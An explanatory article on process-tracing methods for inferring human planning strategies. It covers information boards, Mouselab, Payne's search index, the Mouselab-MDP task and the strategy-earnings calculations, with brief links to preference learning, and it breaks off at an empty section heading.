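# Process-tracing methods for inferring how a person plans

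## What is a planning strategy, and why do choices not reveal it?

Process-tracing methods are techniques for finding out how a person reaches a decision, rather than what they decide. Researchers record which pieces of information people inspect, in what order, and when they stop, or ask people to talk while they think. Psychologists use the term "process data" for these records of clicks, gaze, speech and timing. In studies of planning, researchers use the methods to infer how someone thinks ahead, meaning which possible futures they consider and which they never get to.

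Suppose Ana and Ben each plan a two-night road trip from the same town. They can spend the first night on the coast and the second at a harbour or a clifftop village, or the first night in the hills and the second at a lake or a spa. Neither knows how good any of these places is, so they look them up. Ana looks up the coast, likes it, looks up the harbour, likes it even more, and books both. Ben first looks up all four places for the second night and finds the harbour and the lake equally attractive. He then compares the coast with the hills, decides the coast is the better stop on the way, and also books the coast and the harbour. Someone who saw only their bookings could not tell that they had planned differently.

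### Planning as search through a tree

Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026), in *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, define planning as mentally simulating where different courses of action would lead and choosing the one with the highest expected value. Cognitive scientists mostly model it as search through a decision tree, in which each branching point is a situation and each branch is an action one could take there. The road trip is a small tree with the town as its root. Two branches lead from the town to the coast and the hills, and two more leave each of those.

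The standard formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). It lists the states (the town and the six possible stops), the actions (the roads available from each), the transitions (where each road leads, and with what probability if that is uncertain) and the rewards (what each stop is worth). Suppose each stop is equally likely to be worth −10, −5, +5 or +10, so a stop nobody has looked up has an expected value of zero. Suppose also that the actual values are +5 for the coast, −5 for the hills, +10 for the harbour, −5 for the cliffs, +10 for the lake and +5 for the spa. The route by coast and harbour then totals 15, the lake route totals 5, and the other two total 0.

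A planning operation is the act of considering one possible future state and what it would bring. Ana performs two and Ben six. The belief state is everything the planner has uncovered so far, which for Ana at the moment of booking is "coast +5, harbour +10, the rest unknown". A planning strategy is a rule that determines which future state to consider next, given the belief state, and when to stop and act. The part that determines when to stop is called the stopping rule.

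People need such rules because the tree grows too fast to search in full. Kuperwajs and colleagues point out that K options at each of N decisions give K^N possible sequences. Two options at each of eight moves give 256 sequences, and a chess player has about thirty legal moves to consider at every turn.

Computer science has several classical search orders. A breadth-first planner considers everything one step away before anything two steps away, and so looks at the coast and the hills before any second-night stop. A depth-first planner follows one route to its end before trying another. A best-first planner always looks further along the path that currently looks best. After finding that the coast is worth +5, a best-first planner expects 5 from a route through it and 0 from a route through the unexamined hills, and so looks next at the harbour or the cliffs. If the coast had been worth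 −5, a best-first planner would have turned to the hills, while a depth-first planner would still have continued along the coast route. Ana's two look-ups therefore fit depth-first and best-first search equally well. Ben's look-ups fit none of the three search orders. He uses a goal-setting strategy, inspecting possible final outcomes first and then choosing a path towards a good one.

Strategies also differ in when they stop searching. A satisficing planner stops as soon as a plan's value reaches a threshold; with a threshold of 15, Ana stops after the harbour. Another rule is to stop once the best path leads the next-best by a wide enough margin. Planners can also save effort by leaving out parts of the tree. Pruning means dropping a path once its value falls below some level. For example, someone who finds −5 at the hills and looks no further along that path never learns about the lake.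 A depth limit means ignoring everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and a limit of one step makes the strategy myopic. People may well combine these shortcuts. Combining each of the three search orders with any subset of the four shortcuts gives 48 candidate strategies, not counting different threshold values.

### What a choice leaves out

The choice reveals very little of this. It depends on the planner's belief state when planning stops, not on the order in which the planner built up that state. The choice also shows only which route looked best given those beliefs. For example, the same route looked best to Ana, who knew two values, and to Ben, who knew six.

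This small map has only four routes but 1,957 possible inspection sequences, counting every order in which a person might look things up and every point at which they might stop. The gap is much larger in one version of Mouselab-MDP, a laboratory task in which people click on a map to uncover rewards before they choose a route. This version has 16 hidden rewards: four places one move from the start, one more behind each of these, and two behind each of those. A person makes three moves and has eight possible routes, but there are over 2.7 billion possible inspection sequences, even though the rules allow clicks only on places next to the start or next to a place already uncovered. The person uncovers every reward in about one billion of these sequences and stops early in the rest.

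The count somewhat overstates the practical problem, since nobody supposes that people inspect maps in a random order. Choices also provide some evidence about strategy. When a poor first stop leads to an excellent second one, a myopic planner will choose the wrong route, while a planner who looks two steps ahead will not. If researchers give people many problems on which the candidate strategies predict different choices, the results will support some strategies more than others.

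### What researchers can infer from choices alone

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), a well-known study of pruning, shows how much this approach can achieve. In the study, 46 volunteers used two keys to move between six boxes on a screen. From each box, each key led to one fixed other box. Moves brought +140, +20 or −20 pence, except for some that brought a large loss of 70, 100 or 140 pence, depending on the group. The volunteers first memorised the map. Then, starting from a random box, they had to make between two and eight moves and earn as much as they could. On half of the trials, they had to enter their last two to four moves together, without seeing any result in between.

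Huys and colleagues had no record of what anybody considered. They wrote down several accounts of how people might value a move, turned each into a probability for every choice, and compared the fits with a penalty for extra parameters. In the simplest account people look all the way to the end of the tree, and the value of a move is its own reward plus the best total obtainable afterwards. The move that people made was the one with the higher value 77% of the time. A more forgiving account supposes that people break off the search at each step with probability γ and count whatever lies beyond as zero:

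$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\gamma)\,\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s, r(s,a) is the immediate reward, and s′ is the state that the action leads to. The pruning account splits γ into two probabilities of stopping, one after a large loss and one after any other move. This account fitted the choices better still, and the estimated probability of stopping was higher after large losses for 40 of the 46 volunteers. Huys and colleagues then added a learned attraction to boxes that had yielded high rewards in the past, and this final model predicted 91% of choices.

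A person may avoid a move because they search in an unusual way or because they have an unusually strong dislike of losing, and the choice alone doesn't show which. Suppose a move leads to a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140, for a total of +40. Someone who stops thinking at the loss will value the sequence at −100. Someone who considers the whole sequence but minds the loss as if it were 240 will also value it at −100, so both will avoid the move.

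To separate pruning from a stronger aversion to losses, Huys and colleagues fitted models in which each size of gain and loss could have its own subjective weight. People weighted the largest losses about 1.4 times as heavily as gains of the same size. But models with these weights and no pruning fitted the choices poorly, and adding pruning improved the fit. Adding free weights to the best pruning model did not improve the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. In the group that faced losses of 140, pruning cost no money, because an equally good route without the large loss always existed. In the other groups it did cost money, yet people pruned about as much. Huys and colleagues concluded that people reflexively stop thinking further along a route when they encounter a large loss, whether or not doing so costs them money.

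This evidence is about as good as inference from choices gets, and it makes a strong case that something like pruning happened. *Computational Mechanisms Underlying Multi-Step Planning Deficits in Methamphetamine Use Disorder* reports that the pruning model again outperformed a model without pruning in later data from a version of the same task. But the equation above only gives a value to each move. It does not represent the order in which a person considered the branches, so it cannot distinguish between strategies that stop searching at the same places. Different algorithms can also produce similar data. Kuperwajs and colleagues note that a "plan-until-habit" scheme, in which people search forward to some depth and then rely on values learned from past experience, reproduces several results from the task, including the effect of reward size on the direction of planning.

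Discounting is a harder problem because it can be interpreted in two ways that predict the same choices in such a task. Huys and colleagues read γ as the chance that a person stops searching. An economist could read the discount factor, 1 − γ, as impatience, meaning that the person sees the later rewards but cares less about them. In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting*, Sass, Gönner and colleagues (2025) had 57 younger and 50 older adults steer a spaceship through three moves, and used models to estimate from the choices how many moves ahead each person planned. They assumed that people did not discount later rewards, because the data could not identify discounting and planning depth at the same time. They estimated that the younger group planned about 2.2 moves ahead and the older group about 1.5. If the assumption holds less well for one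 group than the other, some of that gap could be a difference in how much people care about later rewards.

Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same limit in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*. They compared the paths of 65 people collecting "gems" on a grid with those of eight computer planners, which looked between one and eight gems ahead. For each group of problems, the planner that most often matched people best was the one with the minimum depth needed for a solution. This suggests that people adapt their planning to the problem, but it doesn't show how. They might judge the necessary depth from a first impression of the grid, or start with a shallow search and deepen it until they find a solution. Eluchans and colleagues suggest recording eye movements to find out.

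Fitting models to choices is still the usual practice. Kuperwajs and colleagues call it "the primary method" for inferring planning algorithms, while acknowledging that process-tracing tasks exist. Choices are easy to collect, and they come from tasks that people can do in their heads, without an experimenter having to make their thinking observable.

The ambiguity between how a person searches and what they want matters most in preference learning, which infers what a person wants from their behaviour and writes it as a reward function that gives each outcome a number. AI researchers often call this inverse reinforcement learning. It requires an observation model, which is an assumption about how likely each behaviour is, given what the person wants. Behaviour alone cannot supply this assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that a reward function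 fits any behaviour perfectly if it sets the reward of every action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual methods assume the person acts approximately optimally, and that even then nobody can recover the exact reward function. The most common assumption is the Boltzmann-rational model, which *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes as the standard model of human decision-making. In the form that *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) sets out, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × reward). The number β measures how rational the person is: at zero the person chooses at random, and the larger it is, the more reliably they pick the best option. The formula treats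 people as if they had evaluated every option, so it describes Ana, who looked up two stops, and Ben, who looked up all six, in the same way.

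## How did researchers first trace decisions through the information people look up?

The earliest process data were speech. From the 1950s on, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, asked people to solve puzzles and say aloud whatever went through their minds. One puzzle in their 1972 book *Human Problem Solving* is the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. A solver might first say that T must be 0, because 5 + 5 makes 10, and then that R must be odd, because it is twice L plus the 1 carried over. From these transcripts, called think-aloud protocols, Newell and Simon worked out what the solver knew at each moment and which step came next. They then wrote rules of the form "if you know this, do that" and compared the steps the rules produced with those in the transcript.

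However, what people say about their own thinking can be incomplete or inaccurate, as Jain, Callaway and colleagues (2022) point out in *A computational process-tracing method for measuring people’s planning strategies*.

### From information boards to Mouselab

In a 1976 study, the psychologist John Payne recorded what information people looked up while they thought aloud about a choice. He used an information board, a grid with a row for each option and a column for each attribute, such as an apartment's rent or size. The board hid each value until the person asked to see it, so the experimenter could list what the person had looked at and in what order. Payne found that people relied more on shortcuts when they had more options to choose from.

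In the 1980s, Eric Johnson, Payne, David Schkade and James Bettman turned the board into a computer program called Mouselab. It shows a table of closed boxes. A box opens when the cursor enters it and closes when the cursor leaves, so a person can see only one value at a time. The program records the order of the look-ups and how long each box stays open. Its designers estimated that moving between boxes takes less than a tenth of a second, so the pace depends mainly on how long people take to decide where to look. Researchers have used a web version, MouselabWEB, since 2004.

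Suppose Ana is choosing between three flats, and the boxes hide these scores out of 10:

| | Rent | Size | Location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat A | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| Flat B | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| Flat C | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Ana cares most about rent (a weight of 0.5), then size (0.3), then location (0.2). If she uses weighted adding, she multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results for each flat. Flat A gets 6.1, flat B 5.9 and flat C 6.7, so she takes flat C. She would naturally finish one flat before starting on the next, opening A's rent, size and location, then B's, then C's.

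Ana could instead use elimination by aspects, a strategy that Amos Tversky described in 1972. It starts with the most important attribute, drops every option below a cutoff, and moves on to the next attribute until one option remains. With a cutoff of 5, she opens the three rents and drops flat B, then opens the sizes of A and C and drops flat A. She chooses flat C again, after five look-ups instead of nine.

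Payne's search index separates these two records. It uses the moves from each box to the next:

$$\text{index} = \frac{n_{\text{option}} - n_{\text{attribute}}}{n_{\text{option}} + n_{\text{attribute}}}$$

Here n_option is the number of moves to a different attribute of the same option, and n_attribute is the number of moves to the same attribute of a different option. Moves that change both don't count, and neither does reopening the same box. Weighted adding gave eight moves. Six stayed within a flat, and the other two went from one flat's location to the next flat's rent and don't count, so the index is (6 − 0)/(6 + 0) = +1. Elimination by aspects gave four moves. Three stayed within an attribute, and the other went from C's rent to A's size and doesn't count, so the index is (0 − 3)/(0 + 3) = −1.

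A positive index therefore suggests weighted adding, or a simpler version that ignores the weights. A negative index suggests elimination by aspects or take-the-best, which chooses the option that is best on the most important attribute and looks at the next attribute only to break a tie. Using take-the-best, Ana would open the three rents and choose flat A. Her index would again be −1, so to distinguish take-the-best from elimination by aspects, researchers also need to know how many boxes a person opened and how unevenly they divided their time between attributes.

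The index also depends on things that have nothing to do with strategy. If Ana adds up the same nine scores but reads flat B from right to left, her two moves between flats now stay within an attribute, and her index drops to (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = +0.5. The shape of the table matters too. With two flats and eight attributes, every box has seven others in its row and only one in its column, so someone clicking at random would score about +0.75. Böckenholt and Hynan (1994), in *Caveats on a process-tracing measure and a remedy*, worked out how the index behaves under random clicking and warned that it can lead to wrong conclusions about a person's strategy. They derived an alternative that measures how far a search departs from randomness. For a table with O options and A attributes, and a search with N moves of any kind, it is

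$$\frac{\sqrt{N}\left[\frac{OA}{N}\,(n_{\text{option}} - n_{\text{attribute}}) - (A - O)\right]}{\sqrt{O^2(A-1) + A^2(O-1)}}$$

The score is measured in standard deviations, and random clicking gives an average of zero whatever the shape of the table. Ana scores about 3.2 when she uses weighted adding and about −2.3 when she uses elimination by aspects.

### Strategies under time pressure

In *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (1986), Payne, Bettman and Johnson used Mouselab to test whether people change strategy when the problem changes. The journal version, published in 1988, became one of the best-known studies in the field.

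Payne and colleagues began with a simulation of what a sensible person ought to do. They broke ten strategies down into elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two, and used the number of steps as a measure of effort. They scored accuracy on a scale from 0 for choosing at random to 1 for weighted adding, which took 160 steps on average. When some attributes had much larger weights than others, using only the most important attribute reached 0.90 with 60 steps. When the weights were similar, adding up the values without weights reached 0.89 with 85 steps. With a limit of 50 steps, weighted adding often stopped before covering every option, and its accuracy fell to 0.28. Under this limit, elimination by aspects did best when the weights were unequal, at 0.65, and unweighted adding did best when they were similar, at 0.72.

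They then tested 16 undergraduates on 40 problems each. In each problem, the student chose one of four gambles. Each gamble had four possible outcomes, with payoffs from 1 cent to $9.99, and the probability of each outcome was the same for all four gambles. The probabilities served as the weights and the outcomes as the attributes. The four probabilities were similar in half of the problems and differed widely in the other half. Half of the problems of each type had a 15-second limit, whereas people in pilot studies had taken about 50 seconds without a limit. At the end, each student played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

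| | No limit | 15 seconds | Similar probabilities | Unequal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 28.9 | 23.8 |
| Seconds per look-up | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| Search index | −0.22 | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.37 |

Under time pressure, the students looked at each value more briefly and spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome. They also shifted towards comparing gambles on one outcome at a time, which had worked better under time pressure in the simulation. But this last effect is weak, because the index moved by only 0.06 (p = 0.059) and the test treated hundreds of trials from 16 people as separate observations, which tends to make effects look more certain than they are. The probabilities had about four times as large an effect on the index. This effect appeared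 again in a second experiment with ten other students, whose index was 0.12 for similar probabilities and −0.13 for unequal ones. It is the stronger evidence that people adapt their strategy to the problem, because in the simulation the two types of problem differed in which shortcut was accurate but hardly at all in how much effort each shortcut took.

The second experiment had a milder limit of 25 seconds. The students again sped up, but their index did not change. Payne and colleagues suggested that people respond to time pressure in a fixed order: they first work faster, then concentrate on the most important information, and change strategy only if that is not enough. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on a comparison between two small groups, and ten people may have been too few to show a shift as small as the one in the first experiment.

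The effect of the time limit also depended on practice. In the first half of the first experiment, the limit cut the students' accuracy from 0.63 to 0.33. In the second half, accuracy was almost the same without the limit (0.61) as with it (0.63).

### Looking ahead in games

Economists and psychologists studying bargaining were the first researchers to use Mouselab on a task that, unlike choosing a flat or a gamble, requires thinking ahead. Camerer, Johnson and colleagues (1993) used a three-round game in *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*. In the first round, one player proposes how to divide $5.00. If the other player refuses, the sum shrinks to $2.50 and the other player makes the next proposal. If the first player refuses that proposal, the sum shrinks to $1.25 and the first player proposes again. If the third proposal is also refused, both players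 get nothing.

A player can solve this game by backward induction, which means starting from the last round. In round three, the first player could keep almost all of the $1.25, since the other player would otherwise get nothing. In round two, the other player would therefore have to offer $1.25 and would keep the remaining $1.25. So in round one, the first player needs to offer only $1.25 and can keep $3.75.

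People offered far more than that, an average of $2.11, in the experiments that Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002) describe in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*. The offers alone fit two different explanations. People may work out the smaller offer but prefer to be fair, or expect the other player to reject it as unfair. Or they may never think as far as round three.

Johnson and colleagues tested these explanations in two ways. First, they hid the three sums in Mouselab boxes. Someone doing backward induction should look up the last sum first and then work back towards the first round. People did not look at the sums in this order, and Johnson and colleagues concluded that people look only a limited distance ahead. Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000) report in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games* that people whose searches came closer to the backward pattern also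 tended to make or accept offers closer to $1.25.

Second, they had people bargain with a computer player, described as playing the game perfectly. People have no reason to be fair to a computer, or to fear that it will refuse an offer out of spite. Yet the average offer fell only from $2.11 to $1.84. After instruction in backward induction, it fell to $1.22. Replacing the human opponent therefore removed $0.27 of the $0.86 gap between the original average offer and the $1.25 solution, and teaching people how to think ahead removed the rest. These shares are rough, because the instruction may also have given people an idea of what the experimenters wanted. Still, an analyst who saw only the $2.11 offers and assumed that people had thought the game through would have greatly overestimated how much they care about fairness.

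People also fail at backward induction when they have more to gain. Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022), in *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, study more than 40 years of choices in a sequential game on the American television show *The Price Is Right*. There are no Mouselab records for those contestants, so researchers have to infer from their choices what they considered beforehand.

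Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2001) used Mouselab to study how people reason about each other. Their participants played 18 games in which both players choose at the same time. In the following example, which is simpler than most of their games, Ana chooses a row and Ben chooses a column. Each cell gives Ana's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben: left | Ben: right |
|---|---|---|
| Ana: top | 60, 30 | 20, 50 |
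| Ana: bottom | 30, 20 | 40, 70 |

Ana might choose the bottom row for any of three reasons. She may have worked out that Ben does better on the right whatever she does, so she would get 40 from the bottom row and only 20 from the top. She may be a pessimist, who picks the row with the better worst case (30 rather than 20) and never thinks about Ben. Or she may be an altruist, who aims for the cell with the largest total.

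Her look-ups can narrow this down. The pessimist needs only her own payoffs. The altruist has to add Ana's payoff to Ben's in every cell, so she should move back and forth between the two. Someone predicting Ben's choice needs all of his payoffs, but only her own payoffs in the column she expects him to choose.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues defined nine types of player and worked out what each would have to look up in each game. They assumed that players open every box their type needs at least once, and that when the type needs to compare two payoffs, they open those two boxes one after the other at some point. The second assumption is weaker, since a player who remembers the payoffs can compare them without reopening the boxes. As a check, the researchers trained a separate group to find the equilibrium, the pair of choices from which neither player would gain by switching alone. These players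 satisfied both assumptions, within the tolerance of the test, 94% of the time when they found the equilibrium and 47% of the time when they chose something else.

### From indices to statistical classification

An index describes a search, but it doesn't give the probability that a person used a particular strategy. Costa-Gomes and colleagues calculated that probability with a mixture model. They assumed that each player belongs to one type throughout the 18 games and normally makes that type's choice, but with some probability ε slips and picks at random. In a game with two options, a random pick is right half the time, so a player of type k makes that type's choice with probability 1 − ε_k/2. If the player's choices match the type in x of T such games, the probability of those choices is

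$$\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon_k}{2}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{\varepsilon_k}{2}\right)^{T-x}$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of a player's choices under each type by how common that type is, then compares the results across types. Suppose two types are equally common and both slip with probability 0.2. If a player's choices match the first type in 10 of 11 games and the second in 7, the player is 729 times as likely to be the first type as the second.

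This method assigned 38 of 45 players to a single type with a probability of at least 0.90, using only their choices. The largest group, with 20 players, was "level 2". A level-2 player picks the best reply to a naive partner, one who treats all of the other side's choices as equally likely. Another nine players were either naive or optimists, who aim for the highest possible payoff. Choices could not separate these two types because both make the same choices in all 18 games. Five more belonged to a type that assumes the partner will avoid any choice that is always worse for the partner, and treats the partner's remaining choices as equally likely.

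Costa-Gomes and colleagues then added the look-ups to the model, so that each type was judged on how well it predicted both what a player looked at and what they chose. The naive and level-2 types now each accounted for nearly half of the players, while the shares of optimists and of the type that rules out bad choices fell. Level 2 and the type that rules out bad choices make similar choices in most of the games but require quite different searches, and the level-2 search matched the records better. The result depends on how far one trusts the assumptions about search. Costa-Gomes and colleagues put the combined share of naive and level-2 players between 65% and 90%.

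Böckenholt and Hynan had proposed a similar step for tables of options and attributes. Their latent-class model sorts people into a few groups by how they acquire information, without using a cutoff on an index. But the model gives each person one fixed type, so it cannot describe Payne's students, who searched differently from one problem to the next.

Later Bayesian models relaxed that assumption. In *Testing Adaptive Toolbox Models*, Scheibehenne, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2013) treat a person as having a repertoire of strategies and estimate from their responses how often they use each one. A larger repertoire can fit almost anything, so the method penalises strategies that don't improve the predictions enough. In *Understanding the Complexity of Simple Decisions*, Lee, Gluck and Walsh (2019) model choices together with several other kinds of behaviour and allow a person to change strategy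 during the experiment. Lee and Gluck (2021) focus on these changes in *Modeling Strategy Switches in Multi-attribute Decision Making*. The timing of switches matters because someone who uses take-the-best for 20 trials and weighted adding for the next 20 has the same repertoire, in the same proportions, as someone who alternates between the two, but only the first pattern suggests learning.

Another approach is to train a classifier on examples labelled with the correct strategy. *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* (Skirzyński, Jain and Lieder, 2023) describes one such system, which uses features such as reaction time and correctly identified the take-the-best strategy in benchmark tests. Both approaches need a list of candidate strategies in advance, as does the computational microscope of Jain and colleagues, which infers a strategy for each trial of a planning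 task.

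## How does Mouselab-MDP turn planning into clicks?

The original Mouselab suits one-off choices. Skirzyński and colleagues point out that picking one gamble doesn't affect which gambles a person can pick later, whereas in planning each move determines which moves come next. In *Mouselab-MDP*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues (2017) therefore replaced the table of boxes with a map of hidden values. They also released the task as a free plugin for jsPsych, a software library for running psychology experiments in a web browser.

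### What a participant does

In the version that Jain and colleagues use as their main example, a spider sits at the centre of a "web of cash". It first moves left, up or right, then takes a second step in the same direction, and on its third step turns left or right. This gives six routes through 12 places, each of which hides a gain or a loss.

In *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (Callaway, Jain and colleagues, 2022), a place one step away is worth −4, −2, +2 or +4 dollars. Two steps away, the possible values are −8, −4, +4 and +8, and at the far ends they are −48, −24, +24 and +48. The four values at each distance are equally likely, and each place's value is independent of the others.

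Participants can click on any place to reveal its reward for a fee of $1, but clicking doesn't collect the reward. When they have seen enough, they move the spider with the arrow keys and receive the reward at each place along the route, including places they never uncovered. Their score is the sum of the three rewards minus the fees. The dollars are game money, which the experimenters convert into a much smaller real bonus.

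Suppose Ana and Ben both get this web:

| Direction | First step | Second step | End, turning left | End, turning right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | +4 | −4 | +48 | −24 |
| Up | −2 | +8 | −48 | +24 |
| Right | +2 | +4 | +24 | −24 |

Ana clicks on three of the far ends and finds −48, then +24, then +48. She stops clicking and takes the route to the +48, which earns her 4 − 4 + 48 = $48, or $45 after fees. Ben clicks on the three first steps, sees that the left one is best, and goes left. He hasn't checked either of the two ends on that side, so he guesses, turns left and also gets $45. If he had turned right, he would have lost $27.

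Ana and Ben chose the same route, made the same number of clicks and earned the same score. But the program also records the order and timing of the clicks and the value each one revealed. A researcher can use this log to reconstruct the belief state before every click and see that Ana looked only at final outcomes and Ben only at immediate ones.

### From a click to a planning operation

Researchers need several assumptions to read a log of clicks as a record of planning. Jain and colleagues assume that each planning operation simulates one action in one situation, and that its result is the reward the person expects from that action. They count every simulated action separately, so imagining a whole three-step route at once would count as three operations. They also design the task so that each operation requires one specific click and each click comes from one specific operation.

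In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues call this "a dramatic simplification" of what people do when they plan, but argue that it keeps enough of the structure of planning to be useful. Their data show that people use the values they pay to uncover and rarely make mistakes in adding them up. In an experiment with the same range of rewards at every distance, participants chose the best route, given what they had uncovered, on 98.6% of trials. In a second experiment, where the range grew or shrank with distance, they did so on more than 95% of trials.

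It is harder to show that the clicks capture all of the planning. Uncovered values stay on the screen, so Ana could compare two routes five times without leaving a trace in the log. She could also work out before her first click that the far ends matter most, and the log would contain only the result of that reasoning. In their 2022 study, Callaway and colleagues acknowledge that participants may perform planning operations that the task does not capture. They suggest showing each value only briefly, so that people would have to click each time they needed it. Having to click may also change how people plan, since it makes information harder to get.

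### Choices in the design

Experimenters can set the plugin to reveal a value on "click" or on "hover". A clicked value stays visible until the end of the trial, while a hovered value disappears when the cursor leaves, as in the original Mouselab. Hovering can therefore show how long people look at a value and whether they return to it, but it also requires them to remember what they saw. It also produces accidental look-ups, because the cursor may cross one place on its way to another. Jain and colleagues explain that this is why the plugin charges no fee for hovering. A click is more likely to be deliberate, and most studies of planning strategies use clicks.

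The fee stands in for mental effort. Simulating a future state takes work, but clicking on a circle takes almost none, so without a fee people would have little reason not to uncover the whole web. The fee also puts planning effort in the same units as the rewards, which lets researchers calculate which strategy earns the most. But participants still have an incentive to skip planning because they finish sooner. Callaway and colleagues reduced this incentive by making everyone spend at least seven seconds on each trial.

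In the version with 16 hidden rewards, participants wait three seconds after each click instead of paying the fee. This is closer to ordinary thinking, which takes time rather than money. But experimenters don't know how much a given person minds the wait, so they have to estimate it from the same clicks they are trying to explain.

The fee can also vary from place to place. He and Lieder (2024), in *Experience-driven discovery of planning strategies*, charged 1 point to uncover a place one step away, 3 for a place two steps away and 30 for a far end. In their webs, exactly one direction started with a gain, and of the two ends in that direction, one was worth +50 and the other −50. The best strategy is to find that direction by uncovering the places one step away, then uncover one of its ends. Seeing one end reveals the value of the other, so uncovering both would add no information. He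 and Lieder chose this design because they wanted a strategy that participants were unlikely to know already, and they did not tell participants the fees in advance.

Experimenters also decide which places people may click on. In the three-step web, people can click anywhere, so there are 12 possible first clicks. The 16-reward version described earlier allows clicks only on the search frontier, meaning places next to the start or next to a place already uncovered. Under that rule, the three-step web would have three possible first clicks, and people would need at least three clicks to see any far end, instead of one. The rule fits theories in which people always search forwards from where they are. But it makes Ana's strategy impossible, so researchers cannot tell from the data whether people would plan backwards from a goal if they could.

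Finally, the experimenter chooses how the range of rewards changes with distance. In the three-step web, the far ends account for about 97% of the variance in a route's total reward. Callaway and colleagues chose this pattern because planning matters most when immediate rewards are a poor guide to long-term ones. Their example is the choice between starting to write a paper, unpleasant now but satisfying months later, and watching a YouTube video. Other versions make the first step matter most, or use the same four values (−10, −5, +5 and +10) at every step. Jain and colleagues also describe a five-step version with normally distributed rewards, whose standard deviation rises from 1 at the first step to 8 at the fourth and 32 at the fifth.

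What participants know about this pattern affects how to interpret their first clicks. Callaway and colleagues told people how the range changed with distance and gave them ten practice trials with every reward visible. Someone who then clicks on a first step is ignoring information they have. Without such instructions, the same click might only mean that the person hasn't yet discovered where the large rewards are.

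### What different strategies earn

Someone who doesn't plan pays no fees and takes a random route. Gains and losses are equally likely at every place, so this person earns $0 on average.

Ben's myopic strategy is to uncover all three first steps and go in the best direction. The best of three first steps is worth +4 with probability 37/64, +2 with probability 19/64, −2 with probability 7/64 and −4 with probability 1/64. The rest of the route is worth zero on average, so his expected earnings are

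$$\frac{37(4) + 19(2) + 7(-2) + 1(-4)}{64} - 3 = 2.625 - 3 \approx -0.4$$

On average, Ben would do slightly better by not planning at all.

Ana's goal-setting strategy is to uncover far ends until she finds a +48, or until she has seen all six. She always makes the first click. She makes the second only if the first did not reveal a +48, which has a probability of 3/4, and so on. The expected number of clicks is

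$$1 + \tfrac{3}{4} + \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^3 + \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^4 + \left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^5 \approx 3.3$$

She finds a +48 with probability 1 − (3/4)⁶, or about 0.822. Otherwise she has seen all six ends and takes the best of them, which is +24 with probability 0.162, −24 with probability 0.015 and −48 with probability 0.0002. The places on the way to it are worth zero on average, so the expected value of her route is

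$$0.822(48) + 0.162(24) + 0.015(-24) + 0.0002(-48) \approx 43.0$$

After fees of about $3.3, she earns about $39.7.

Uncovering all 12 places would reveal a better route, worth about $45.3 on average, but the fees would reduce the earnings to $33.3. Ana is right to stop at the first +48, because no single further click could make another route look better. Even if she found −8 on the way there, she would still expect at least $40 from that route. The best possible strategy, which Callaway and colleagues derived by computer, differs from hers only when she has seen all six ends, none is +48, and several tie for best. It then works backwards from the tied ends until one route looks better than the others, and so earns slightly more than her strategy.

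The same two strategies earn very different amounts when the rewards change. The table shows their expected earnings per trial in the three versions of the web, all with the same $1 fee. In each version, Ana stops when she finds the highest value that a far end can have.

| Strategy | Far ends vary most | Same range everywhere | First steps vary most |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | $0 | $0 | $0 |
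| Ben: all three first steps | −$0.4 | $3.6 | $28.5 |
| Ana: far ends until the best possible value | $39.7 | $5.7 | $0.3 |

Ana earns about $40 more than Ben when the far ends vary most, about $2 more when the range is the same everywhere, and about $28 less when the first steps vary most. With equal ranges, the best strategy earns $9.33 according to Callaway and colleagues, so both fall well short of it. Jain and colleagues scored a larger set of strategies from 0 for the worst in each version to 1 for the best. With equal ranges, the ten strategies that people used most often all scored between 0.74 and 1.

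The increasing web separates strategies sharply by design. This is useful for research because participants have a strong reason to find a good strategy, and where they click first is very informative. But the $40 gap results from the chosen rewards and fees, so it doesn't show that short-sighted planning is equally harmful in everyday life. It also doesn't show that people plan badly. In the increasing version, participants in the study by Callaway and colleagues earned an average of $31.3 per trial, about 80% of what the best strategy earned.

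Scores are also much noisier than clicks. The total value of a random route in the increasing web has a standard deviation of about $39, so we can infer little about how someone planned from a single score. Ben, for example, scored $45 by luck, but his clicks on that trial distinguish him from Ana.

All of these calculations are possible because the experimenter knows the rewards. If Ben misses a +48, researchers can attribute this to how he searched, since they know that the place was worth $48 and that he had not uncovered it. In preference learning, researchers start without knowing the rewards. Even in the web, experimenters know what each place pays, but not how much a participant minds losing $48 or how tedious they find the clicking.

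## How is a strategy inferred from a series of clicks?

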